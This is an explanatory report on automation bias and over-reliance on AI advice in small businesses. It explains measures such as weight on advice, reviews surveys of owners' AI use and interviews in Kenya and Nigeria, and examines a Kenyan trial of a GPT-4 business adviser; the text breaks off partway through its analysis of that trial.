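# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI advice in small businesses, with evidence from low-resource settings

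## What is over-reliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking it oneself. A shop owner who asks a chatbot how many loaves to order for Saturday, and orders that number without looking at last Saturday's sales, may be showing it. But the number could be a good one, and the owner could have sound reasons for thinking so. Researchers have tried to distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance since well before chatbots existed, first in people who monitored aircraft and industrial plant.

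Owners of small firms now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about prices, stock, staff, tax and loans. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in response to text. Over-reliance means following wrong advice from the system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires some ability to tell them apart.

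All three terms describe what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist on this because trust is an attitude, and people's behavior does not always match it. An owner may distrust a chatbot and still follow its tax advice because an accountant costs too much. Over-reliance can also occur without much automation bias, as when someone checks a wrong answer carefully but accepts it because they cannot find the mistake. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes most current measures for recording only the outcome, which is not enough to distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

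### From cockpits to chatbots

Early research distinguished two types of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system recommended it, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not mention it. A grocer makes a commission error if she raises the price of eggs on a chatbot's suggestion, despite contrary evidence in her sales book. She makes an omission error if she asks the chatbot to review her plan for a food stall and overlooks the licence because the chatbot did not mention it.

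*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students sat at a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

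Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students working without one overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Their own reports do not suggest that they did this because they overestimated the aid. Afterwards, they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%.

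Yet the students with the aid got more events right overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because it helped them on the many occasions when it worked. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) say in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which appears to cover the same experiment, that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events the aid missed, but not of the whole session. Either result alone would mislead a reader about the aid's effect.

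The simulation also gave its students a second instrument that was always right, which few shop owners have. A commission error, as originally defined, means following the machine's instruction without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An owner with no sales records and no one to ask has little to check the advice against, so if she follows wrong advice, it is harder to call that a lapse of attention.

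Researchers adopted more terms as automation spread. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed calling excessive reliance "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse", and Ibrahim and colleagues still use both terms to make the point that either failure is harmful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined research on operators who stop monitoring a machine with research on people who defer to its recommendations, which had mostly been studied separately. By then, researchers were also studying the problem in medicine. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a later experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that was deliberately wrong on some scans. On those scans, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among the less experienced readers and to 45% among the most experienced,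 so expertise reduced the effect considerably but did not eliminate it.

### First judgement, advice, final judgement

Most experiments on AI advice now use the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees advice that the experimenter has made wrong in some cases, and then gives a final answer. The change from the first answer to the last measures the advice's influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them.

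*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) includes a typical example, an online game in which participants play a city manager. A card describes a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant programme will receive, and gives figures from earlier programmes. The participant enters a forecast, sees a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and then enters a second forecast. The researchers wrote all the recommendations beforehand, including those labelled as AI, so that they could control what each person saw.

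Where the answers are numbers, researchers compute the weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A baker first guesses that she will sell 40 loaves. The chatbot recommends 60, and she orders 55. Dividing her 15-loaf change by the 20-loaf gap between her guess and the advice gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first guess, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined.

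Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how good the two estimates are. Suppose that the baker's errors and the chatbot's are independent and that neither leans high or low. The weight that makes the final order most accurate on average is then

best weight = (owner's typical error)² / [(owner's typical error)² + (chatbot's typical error)²]

If the baker and the chatbot are each typically off by 10 loaves, the best weight on the chatbot's estimate is 0.5. If the chatbot is typically off by 20 loaves instead, the best weight drops to 0.2, and if it is off by only 5, the weight rises to 0.8. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models people as combining sources by the same rule, but with weights based on how precise they believe each source to be. In this model, a baker who moves 75% of the way to the chatbot's estimate treats it as three times as precise as her own, where precision is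 one over the squared error. This is automation bias if she has no good reason to treat it as that precise.

Laboratory studies usually find that people move too little toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 32% for advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. Where the adviser was as accurate as they were, people would have done better to weight the advice and their own judgment equally. But the right weight depends on the quality of the advice. In one experiment described in the thesis chapter *Context of advice*, the "advice" came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was a mistake. An average can also hide differences between individuals. A mean weight of 40% could come from everyone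 moving 40% of the way, or from four in ten people adopting the advice fully and the rest ignoring it.

When the answers are categories, such as taking a loan or declining it, researchers often measure the switch fraction instead, which is the share of decisions in which a person drops their first answer for the system's. This shows how much the advice influenced people, but to judge whether switching was a good idea, the experimenter also has to know which advice was right.

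### Counting right and wrong advice

Suppose an owner asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions over a year, such as whether to restock an item, extend credit to a customer, or accept a supplier's offer. The chatbot is right 80 times and wrong 20. The owner follows 76 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones.

| | Owner follows | Owner rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 76 (right decision) | 4 (wrong decision) | 80 |
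| Advice is wrong | 12 (wrong decision) | 8 (right decision) | 20 |

The over-reliance rate uses only the bottom row, where the owner accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%. The under-reliance rate uses only the top row, where the owner rejected 4 of 80 correct recommendations, or 5%. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right decision, so the owner made 84 right decisions by accepting 76 correct recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones.

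Suppose the system then improves until it is right 95 times in 100, and the owner starts following every recommendation without thinking. She accepts all five wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance rate is 100%, the worst possible score. But she also makes 95 right decisions, 11 more than before. A study that reported only the rate would show her getting much worse, even though she made fewer mistakes. The rate measures how often a person accepts wrong advice, but the damage also depends on how much of the advice is wrong.

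One way to fix this is to multiply the two rates. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines "overreliance risk" as the rate at which a model gives confident wrong answers times the rate at which people rely on confident answers. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this risk averaged nearly 10% across languages. By the same calculation, the owner's risk is 12% with the first system (20% × 60%) and 5% with the second (5% × 100%).

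The four cells also leave out what the owner would have decided alone. Suppose that on the 20 questions where the advice was wrong, her own first answer had been right 13 times. She kept it 8 times and switched to the system's wrong answer 5 times. On the other 7, her first answer was already wrong and the system gave the same one. All 12 failures count as over-reliance in the table, though the advice caused only 5 of them. Suppose also that on the 80 questions where the advice was right, her first answer had been right 60 times, and the advice corrected 16 of the 20 she had wrong. Alone she would have made 73 right decisions. The advice took away 5 and added 16, which gives the 84.

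Researchers disagree about how to measure over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten others follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of correct first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice (8 of 13, or 62%, for this owner), and "relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice (16 of 20, or 80%). The remaining two studies classify the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or harmful. A "60% over-reliance" in one study may therefore not be comparable with the same figure in another. The second approach is better for questions about harm because it attributes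 to the system only the errors it introduced. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) also compares the AI's performance with the user's own, defining over-reliance as trusting the AI where it performs worse than the user would have, and under-reliance as failing to use it where it performs better.

AI advice can improve accuracy overall even when it causes automation bias. Spichak reports a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans, and AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Removing the AI would have prevented those mistakes but led to a larger number of others.

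### Why chatbots are harder to measure

The measures described so far assume a first answer, a single piece of advice and a known correct answer. An owner's conversation with a chatbot often has none of these. She may ask before she has formed a view, so there is no first estimate from which to calculate the weight on advice. Making her write one down would change the behavior being studied, because researchers use that same step, a form of cognitive forcing, to make people think before they accept advice. She may also ask several follow-up questions and end with a plan that neither she nor the chatbot proposed at the start.

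Ibrahim and colleagues add that an LLM's answer is seldom right or wrong as a whole. It may include arguments for both options, or recommend one for a poor reason. If the owner accepts the argument but rejects the recommendation, it is unclear whether she relied on the system. They suggest that researchers follow the conversation turn by turn, record whether people check sources, and plant errors in controlled studies to see who catches them. They also want to judge reliance by results, so someone who relied on the system and did not reach her goal would count as having over-relied.

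That last proposal appeals to businesses because owners care about profit, but it also lets luck affect the measure. A baker who follows sound advice and loses Saturday's trade to a storm would count as over-reliant, while one who follows a bad forecast in a lucky week would not. Luck averages out over many owners and weeks, so the best evidence of this kind comes from large trials with a comparison group.

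### What is different about a small firm

In a small firm, the owner who asks the question usually also reads the answer and acts on it, often on the same day, and nobody else reviews the decision first. A larger company may have a bookkeeper who queries an odd order or a manager who has to sign for a loan, but these colleagues may not catch the error. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared people who worked alone with pairs who shared responsibility for the monitoring, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Someone in a larger firm may still notice the error later in its accounts or stock records, but many small firms keep few such records.

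The over-reliance rate counts each piece of wrong advice followed as one error, whether it leads to surplus bread or a missed tax deadline. This matters when an owner has little in reserve. An owner with $300 could absorb, with difficulty, twelve poor bread orders that lose $20 each over a season, but she could not cover a single $400 penalty for filing her taxes late. If the advice about the filing date was the only wrong advice she followed, her over-reliance rate could be low that season and the damage still severe.

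These conditions are sharper in a low-resource setting, meaning a place or community where money, expert advice, connectivity or digital skills are scarce. The term covers poor and rich countries alike: a market trader who buys mobile data by the day works in such a setting, and so may a café owner in a declining town in a wealthy country, if the nearest accountant charges more than she clears in a week. (Computer scientists also speak of "low-resource languages", those with little digital text to train a model on. The two often go together, though a trader can lack money and advice while speaking fluent English.)

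Digital literacy is the ability to use devices, applications and online information for one's own purposes. AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, and being able to judge their output. A person may have strong digital literacy but little AI literacy. AI advice may also have context misfit, which means that it reads well but does not fit local institutions, language or people. An example is a suggestion to apply for a bank overdraft in a town where traders borrow from a savings group.

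Few of the standard experiments resemble these conditions. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 tested lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience, and seven simulated the AI system. Judge-advisor research has included participants in Chile, China and India, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), but most of it still comes from Western countries. An online participant who accepts a bad forecast loses at most a small bonus. A business owner has money at stake, which might make her more careful, but running a shop at the same time might have the opposite effect. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger, so it matters throughout this report whether a finding comes from small firms, from other workers in low-resource settings, or from people answering questions on a screen.

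### How to read a trial result

A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment by chance, so that later differences can be credited to the treatment. With business owners, researchers might give half of them an AI adviser and the other half something else, then compare sales and profits some months later. They often report the difference in standard deviations, as in a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for entrepreneurs. A standard deviation measures how widely firms differ to begin with, and dividing by it lets a reader compare trials that used different currencies or measures of performance.

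Suppose firms without the adviser earn $200 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $150. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is then $15 a month, or 7.5% of average profit. If profits followed a bell curve, the same effect would lift a firm from the middle to above about 54% of firms. But small firms' profits rarely follow a bell curve, because a few firms earn many times what the rest do. Those few increase the standard deviation, so an effect that looks tiny on this scale can be worth having for an ordinary shop.

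In a trial of 600 firms, with 300 in each group and no adjustment for earlier performance, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.16 standard deviations either side of the estimated effect. An estimated gain of 0.1 would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.26. Adjusting for earlier profits narrows the interval, while analysing a subgroup of only 300 firms widens it to about 0.23 either side. The adviser may still have an effect even if a trial finds none on average, because the interval can include real gains or losses and because gains for some owners can cancel losses for others.

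In a trial of this kind, the difference between the groups is the net effect of access to the adviser. It combines the effects of good advice, bad advice, ignored advice and hours spent typing, so it is not a measure of over-reliance. If profits fall, owners may have followed wrong recommendations, or they may have followed reasonable ones that they lacked the cash or skill to carry out. To tell these apart, researchers need the conversations as well as the accounts, and someone who can judge which recommendations were wrong for each firm.

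## How far do small business owners hand decisions over to AI?

A baker might use a chatbot to write a caption for a photograph of her bread, ask it what to charge for the bread, or print the price it suggests on her labels without working out what the flour cost her. She hands a decision over only in the last case, but a survey of whether firms "use AI" would count all three the same way.

### How many owners use AI

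According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of employers with four or fewer employees surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Use grew over those months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 14% of retail businesses used AI.

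Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so an owner who used a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully answer no. It now asks about any business function, which makes older figures a poor baseline for newer ones. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to extra questions on AI in the same survey, which came from only around 10% of the firms the Bureau had contacted.

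The Bureau surveys only firms with employees, so it misses owners who work alone. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, a June 2026 brief, covers US owners with fewer than ten employees, including those with none. Its data come from a 2025 survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which sampled people at random to represent the whole country. Among owners with one to nine employees, 20% used generative AI, up from 9.5% a year earlier. Among solo owners, who run 83.7% of US businesses, 8.4% did.

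The solo owners were no more likely than employers to report poor technical skills, but they were more likely to think that AI was irrelevant to their work (32% against 21%). Having a website or social media page was the best predictor of AI use; 19.3% of owners with one used AI, compared with 2.8% of those without. The brief also reports that AI users had more trouble than non-users with taxes, finding customers and raising capital, though the two groups felt about equally confident with digital technology. Owners may turn to AI where they lack help, which is also where they would find its answers hardest to check. But it may instead be that growing firms have more of these problems and more interest in new tools, and a one-time survey cannot separate the two explanations.

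*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In its latest survey, 61% of small and medium-sized firms used AI. The OECD reached these 2,018 firms through companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and Wolt, which sent the questionnaire to businesses on their platforms. All respondents therefore had some experience with digital tools, and the paper warns against treating them as typical. In official data for 2025, the OECD's figure for small firms is 17%. The sample is also uneven, with 1,376 responses from Japan and 23 each from Finland and the United States. Most of the averages give each country equal weight, so one American response counts as much as about 60 Japanese ones.

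Companies that sell to small firms publish similar or higher numbers. *Small Businesses Are Using AI* reports an online survey by Simply Business, which sells business insurance. Fortune (2026) covered a survey of "small business operators" by the bank Goldman Sachs, but the bank's *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) specifies that the respondents were participants in its own support programme, 10,000 Small Businesses. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, gives the official figure for the United Kingdom.

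| Source | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Enterprise Opportunity | US owners with no employees, selected by chance | 8.4% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms with up to four employees, official survey | under 20% |
| Association for Enterprise Opportunity | US owners with one to nine employees, selected by chance | 20% |
| Bennett School | UK firms with fewer than 50 employees, official survey | 26% |
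| Bianchini and colleagues | Firms on digital platforms in 12 countries | 61% |
| Simply Business | 1,047 US owners, online | 62% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1,256 US owners in its own programme | over 75% |

The surveys in the table differ in country, date and questions, but much of the spread in their results is probably due to how they found respondents. The lower figures are the better guide to the typical very small firm, though they come from wealthy countries. None of the surveys covers market traders or shopkeepers in poor countries.

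### How many ask it for advice

Much of this use is writing. In the OECD survey, 70% of firms with off-the-shelf AI tools used them for marketing content, 56% for drafting documents and 46% for generating ideas. *Delete. Automate. Delegate*, from the UK's Small Business Commissioner, also reports that drafting emails or social media posts was the most common use in a short survey, but it gives no sample size.

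The most direct figure on advice comes from a survey of 1,250 UK business owners by Worldpay, a payments company whose customers include small firms. TechRadar's *Younger business owners are turning to AI for business advice* reports that 53% used AI tools for business advice, rising to about 60% of those aged 25 to 34. Owners also named YouTube (51%), search engines (47%), LinkedIn (41%), Facebook or Instagram (37%) and TikTok (31%), so the average owner used between two and three of these six sources. Most (93%) also trusted family and friends. TechRadar infers that owners use AI to check what friends and relatives tell them, but the percentages show only that many owners have both kinds of source, not which one they follow when the two disagree.

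The finding that 53% of UK owners ask AI for advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that 26% of small UK firms use AI at all. Worldpay may have reached owners who use digital tools more than most. Official surveys may also miss some advice-seeking, because an owner who asks ChatGPT about a supplier on her own phone may not think of it as her firm using AI. Both explanations could be true, and neither source shows how much each contributes.

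Other surveys measure advice only indirectly. Bonney and colleagues found that 45% of US firms that used AI applied it to strategy and business development. About 18% of firms used AI, so this is roughly 8% of all firms, large and small. The category is broad enough to include both asking AI whether to open a second shop and using it to tidy up pitch slides. In the OECD survey, 21% of firms used generative AI to meet their needs for digital skills, compared with 29% that hired outside consultants and 24% that turned to people they knew. This is close to advice, but on how to use technology rather than on what to stock or charge.

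Simply Business reports that 51% of owners used AI for research and brainstorming and 31% for financial management and bookkeeping, but only 10% would let it handle their business insurance. The company presents this as evidence that owners trust AI less when the stakes are higher. That may well be right, and 36% named accuracy as a barrier. But Simply Business sells insurance, so it has an interest in finding that owners do not want a chatbot to arrange it. Mistakes in bookkeeping can also be expensive, and 31% is a sizeable share to be using AI for it.

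Some public bodies encourage owners to ask AI for advice. The Small Business Commissioner recommends that owners who do not know where to begin describe their work, skills and budget to an AI system and ask which tool would help them most. It also recommends trying the tool free before paying for it, which lets owners test the AI's recommendation before spending money. Owners can rarely test advice about a loan or a tax deadline this way.

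### How many act on the advice without checking

The nearest official figure comes from *AI Adoption Research* by the UK government's technology department, DSIT, in which 84% of businesses that used AI said that people had at least some input into its outputs or decisions, or checked them. The figure covers firms of all sizes and relies on one person's answers for each firm. According to the *AI Adoption Research Report*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked for whoever was responsible for technology, so the survey could not capture staff who used AI unofficially. The standard of "at least some input or checking" is also easy to meet. An owner who glances at a sales forecast before ordering could meet it, as could one who compares the forecast with two years of receipts.

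Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% of employees in a US survey said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, surveyed over 1,000 employed adults. Small-business owners seem warier. Bluevine (2026), a financial services company, surveyed 942 US owners and financial decision-makers and reports that 78% did not fully trust AI with low-level tasks without oversight. But this figure describes an attitude, and distrust need not lead to checking, as with the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

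The share of owners who ask AI for advice (53%) can't be multiplied by the share of users who rarely check its output (35%) to conclude that about 19% of owners act on unchecked advice. The first figure describes British owners who want advice, and the second describes American employees who may be producing anything from emails to spreadsheets.

### What workers in Kenya and Nigeria did with AI output

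Interviews come closer to actual practice. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers, 18 in Kenya and nine in Nigeria, from 21 small and medium-sized businesses. Twelve were owners or founders. Seven of the others worked at the same law firm and gave a group interview. The other businesses included shops, a fashion business, a hiking company and several consultancies. The researchers work for Microsoft Research Africa, and Microsoft makes one of the chatbots that participants used. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

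Most participants used AI to write drafts. A lawyer used it to start a contract clause, then rewrote the whole clause. Another asked how to tell a client politely that his fees were four months late. A financial consultant said that work that used to take two hours now took 30 or 40 minutes. These users already knew roughly what a good result looked like, so when a draft was bad they lost little more than the time it took to fix it.

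One of the twelve owners, a partner in a contracting and supplies business, was an exception. The partner had worked on a joint proposal in a field where the team had no deep experience, and believed AI had allowed them to contribute more than people who knew the field. That may be true, but the interview doesn't show whether the proposal was good or only well written, and the partner may not have been able to tell either. A trainer in the power sector warned against using AI this way, because people cannot review an answer on a subject they do not know. Owners who ask AI about tax or employment law for the first time are usually in the same position as the partner.

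Participants also steered the output over several turns by adding instructions, asking the chatbot how best to phrase a request, and editing the result so that it sounded like them. A digital marketer kept adding prompts until the response was "okay for me". This works well for tone, where the user's satisfaction is a reasonable test. Satisfaction is a weaker test of a fact or forecast, because an owner who keeps revising a sales projection until it looks right may end up with the number she hoped for.

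Some users compared tools. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three of them, and the power-sector trainer kept what several answers had in common and used his or her own judgement on the rest. Agreement between tools is more informative when they make different mistakes. If two chatbots are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 4%. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 20%, and the second opinion raises confidence without improving accuracy. Abdulhamid and colleagues similarly recommend that users treat agreement as a hint about where to look rather than as verification.

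Before anything reached a client, participants did what the researchers call "release work", which means making a draft defensible enough to leave the firm. At the law firm, a librarian checked whether Parliament had changed the legislation, and a partner told staff to go back to the statutes and other primary sources. A sales and marketing lead at an import business found that the links in a chatbot's references were dead. The answer seemed right, but a client might ask where it came from, so the lead had to find real sources. Others did the checking alone, including the financial consultant, who reported cross-checking every response before using it.

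The last practice was fixing answers that didn't fit the local context, such as the legal answers the law firm received that assumed American conditions. Participants rewrote the text, added local details to the prompt, substituted their own sources or tried another tool. When fixing the answers took too long, some gave up on using the tool for that purpose. The head of the hiking company stopped paying for one tool after a month.

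### What they refused to delegate

Several participants set firm limits on their use of AI. The research and development lead at a printing company would let AI analyse figures and identify patterns, but would "never allow it to make financial decisions". The law firm's partner would not rely on it for current law unless the provider committed to keeping up with parliamentary reports. An owner who headed a creative writing business used Google for facts, and others used it for statistics. This owner had not caught the chatbot in an error, but had heard of people who had. The owner who headed the hiking company insisted that someone check the facts in a draft before the business used it.

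The sales and marketing lead restricted ChatGPT in a different way, asking it for emails but never giving it the company's monthly sales. This protects confidential data but also limits the advice ChatGPT can give. A chatbot cannot base a stock recommendation on sales figures it was not given, so an owner who withholds them for good reasons has to remember that the answer is generic.

These refusals show that regular users in small firms can use AI to draft without letting it decide. However, the clearest refusal involving money came from an employee, not an owner. The study does not report how many of the twelve owners held the same view, or whether any of them had asked a chatbot what to charge and simply charged that amount.

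### Would owners check a price as carefully as a client's letter?

The habits in these interviews may not carry over to an owner's private decisions. Participants had to have used generative AI for work at least three times a week over the previous six months, which excluded owners who had given up on it and those who use it only occasionally. Recruiting through LinkedIn, WhatsApp groups, professional associations and referrals, and interviewing in English, also favoured connected professionals over market traders. Abdulhamid and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their participants represent small firms in either country.

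Participants were also describing their own behavior to researchers who asked specifically how they verified things. That question may have made them more likely to remember the times they checked than the times they didn't. Some demonstrated their work on screen, but the researchers relied mainly on what participants said and did not test whether the checks caught errors. We therefore can't know from the interviews what share of wrong answers even the consultant who cross-checked everything caught.

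The more serious difference is what prompted people to check. Of the 27 participants, 21 had client-facing roles, and the researchers found that people verified most carefully when someone outside the firm might challenge the result. A lawyer who cites a repealed statute can lose a client, but nobody asks a grocer to justify ordering 30 crates of tomatoes on a chatbot's recommendation. Customers react to a bad price only after she has set it, and they seldom explain why they bought less. Unless she shows the plan to another trader, at a workshop for instance, she may not learn of a mistake until the tomatoes go unsold.

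On the other hand, the grocer pays for those tomatoes herself, and she may know her trade far better than the chatbot does. The interviews cannot show which matters more, because they focus on work that was being sent outside the firm. They also describe the tools of 2023, when one participant avoided ChatGPT for current information because its knowledge ended in September 2021. Such an obvious limit gives people a reason to check what the chatbot tells them. Newer systems make some of those mistakes less often, so people have less need to check, but they may also lose the habit.

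None of these surveys or interviews measures the share of wrong advice that owners act on, because none recorded which recommendations were wrong for each firm and what the owner did about them.

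## What happened when Kenyan business owners were given an AI adviser?

In 2023, researchers from American business schools tested whether an AI adviser helps small firms earn more. They gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners a chatbot to consult on WhatsApp, then compared their revenue and profit with the other half's. On average, the researchers detected no effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did worse with the chatbot than similar owners did without it, while owners who had been doing well may have gained. The trial did not record which advice was wrong.

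The working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial and revises an earlier version from February 2024. *Management Science* later published the study as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. All three versions report the same pattern, but some of the numbers differ, and the earliest explains the pattern differently.

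### How the trial worked

The researchers found owners through Facebook advertisements for a short paid survey, which did not mention AI. The owners first answered three surveys about their businesses, and the researchers dropped anyone who missed one or failed basic attention checks. They then randomly assigned 322 owners to the AI adviser and 318 to a comparison group, balancing the groups on gender and earlier performance.

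The comparison group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The researchers gave this group some help because owners with the AI adviser might have reported better results to please them if they felt that only they had received help. The researchers also wanted the help to barely affect the firms, and earlier research suggests that owners rarely read such guides. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

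The researchers surveyed the owners four more times over the next two months. Each time, they asked for revenue and profit over the previous seven and 30 days, then combined the four figures into one performance index, measured in standard deviations. They told owners who had closed all their businesses to enter zero, so failed firms stayed in the data. Of the 640 owners, 622 answered all four surveys, so dropouts could have distorted the results only slightly.

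### What owners asked, and what they got back

The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The researchers wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and tested the adviser with Kenyan owners during four months of development. To reduce context misfit, they told GPT-4 to act as a business mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, use simple English and avoid costly or high-tech ideas. GPT-4 might otherwise tell an owner who needs money to approach venture capital funds, but the prompt made it more likely to suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

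The prompt also instructed GPT-4 to find out about the business, then offer three to five numbered suggestions and explain how to carry out each one. If the owner replied with a number, GPT-4 was supposed to expand on that suggestion with three to five more. In the two full conversations that Otis and colleagues print in the appendix to the published article, GPT-4 nearly always gave suggestions without first asking about the business. It asked only once, about the size and location of a cafeteria, and gave five suggestions in the same message, before the owner could answer.

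The researchers told owners that they would be texting with a machine, that its advice might be incorrect or unhelpful, and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to carry out. An introduction of about five minutes also taught them to describe their situation in detail. A farmer, for example, should mention the crop, the size of the plot and the drought instead of just asking how to make more money.

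Of the 322 owners with access, 275 wrote to the adviser at least once according to the working paper, or 281 according to the published appendix. They sent an average of 17 messages, but half of them sent no more than eight or nine, and one sent 402. The average owner received just under 24 suggestions over the trial. The most common headings were community engagement, market research, poultry farming and loyalty programmes. Few small shop owners could try 24 new things in two months, so most had to choose which suggestions to follow.

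### Stronger firms may have gained, and weaker ones lost

Before the trial began, the researchers registered a plan to compare owners below and above the median on the same index of revenue and profit. The two halves had very different results.

| Owners | Working paper: effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Working paper: as a percentage | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | | no detectable effect |
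| Weaker half | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | about 8% worse | nearly 10% worse |
| Stronger half | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | about 15% better | perhaps over 15% better |

Otis and colleagues used both 8% and "nearly 10%" in the February 2024 version, one in the abstract and the other in the body, but this difference matters less than the uncertainty around each estimate. Converted to percentages at the same rate, the intervals run from a 3% to a 13% loss for weaker owners, and from a 2% loss to a 30% gain for stronger ones. The evidence for the loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gain. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues still found the loss and the gap between the two halves statistically significant, but not the gain.

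The estimated gain also depends on how the researchers treated very large firms. To stop a few huge values from dominating, they capped revenue and profit at the 99th percentile, so any figure above that level counted as equal to it. In the working paper, a cap at the 95th percentile reduced the gain for stronger owners from 0.19 to 0.10 standard deviations and increased the loss for weaker owners from 0.09 to 0.13. Part of that increase arises because a lower cap shrinks the standard deviation, so the same loss equals more standard deviations. The researchers had also planned to use a version of the index based on a transformation similar to a logarithm, which produced their weakest results. They set it aside after seeing the data, for the sound reason that firms reporting zero distort it badly.

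"Worse" here means worse than similar owners without the adviser, and many of these firms may still have grown. Average monthly profit across the whole comparison group rose 28%, from 20,097 Kenyan shillings before the trial to 25,699 afterwards. If an owner's profit rose by 15% when it would otherwise have risen by 25%, she earned less than she would have without the advice, but it seems to her to be working because her profit went up. This might help explain why some owners kept using the adviser even though it was hurting firms like theirs, which the researchers could not explain.

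The adviser may still have helped a little on average. Otis and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.2% to 4.4% but acknowledge that their trial was too small to detect an effect that size. In-person business training raises profits by about 10%, according to a review they cite, but it usually costs hundreds of dollars per owner, while the adviser cost a few dollars. A development agency might reasonably consider even a 3% gain good value. But the average combines a loss for the half of owners who were earning less to begin with and a larger, less certain gain for the other half.

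Most earlier experiments had found the opposite. When researchers gave people AI help with press releases, advertisements or customer support, the weaker workers usually gained the most. Those tasks were narrow, and people could use the AI's text almost unchanged. But a shop owner who gets a suggestion from an AI has to decide whether it suits her customers, find the money for it and carry it out.

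### Did weaker owners ask different questions?

The researchers had expected their surveys to show how the adviser worked. They asked about 16 management practices, such as recording every sale and checking competitors' prices, and about innovation, technology, use of time and access to advice. None of these showed a consistent pattern, so they turned to the messages between owners and the adviser, and to what owners wrote in the later surveys about changes to their businesses. This analysis was exploratory. The researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the results, so any explanation they found needs to be confirmed with new data.

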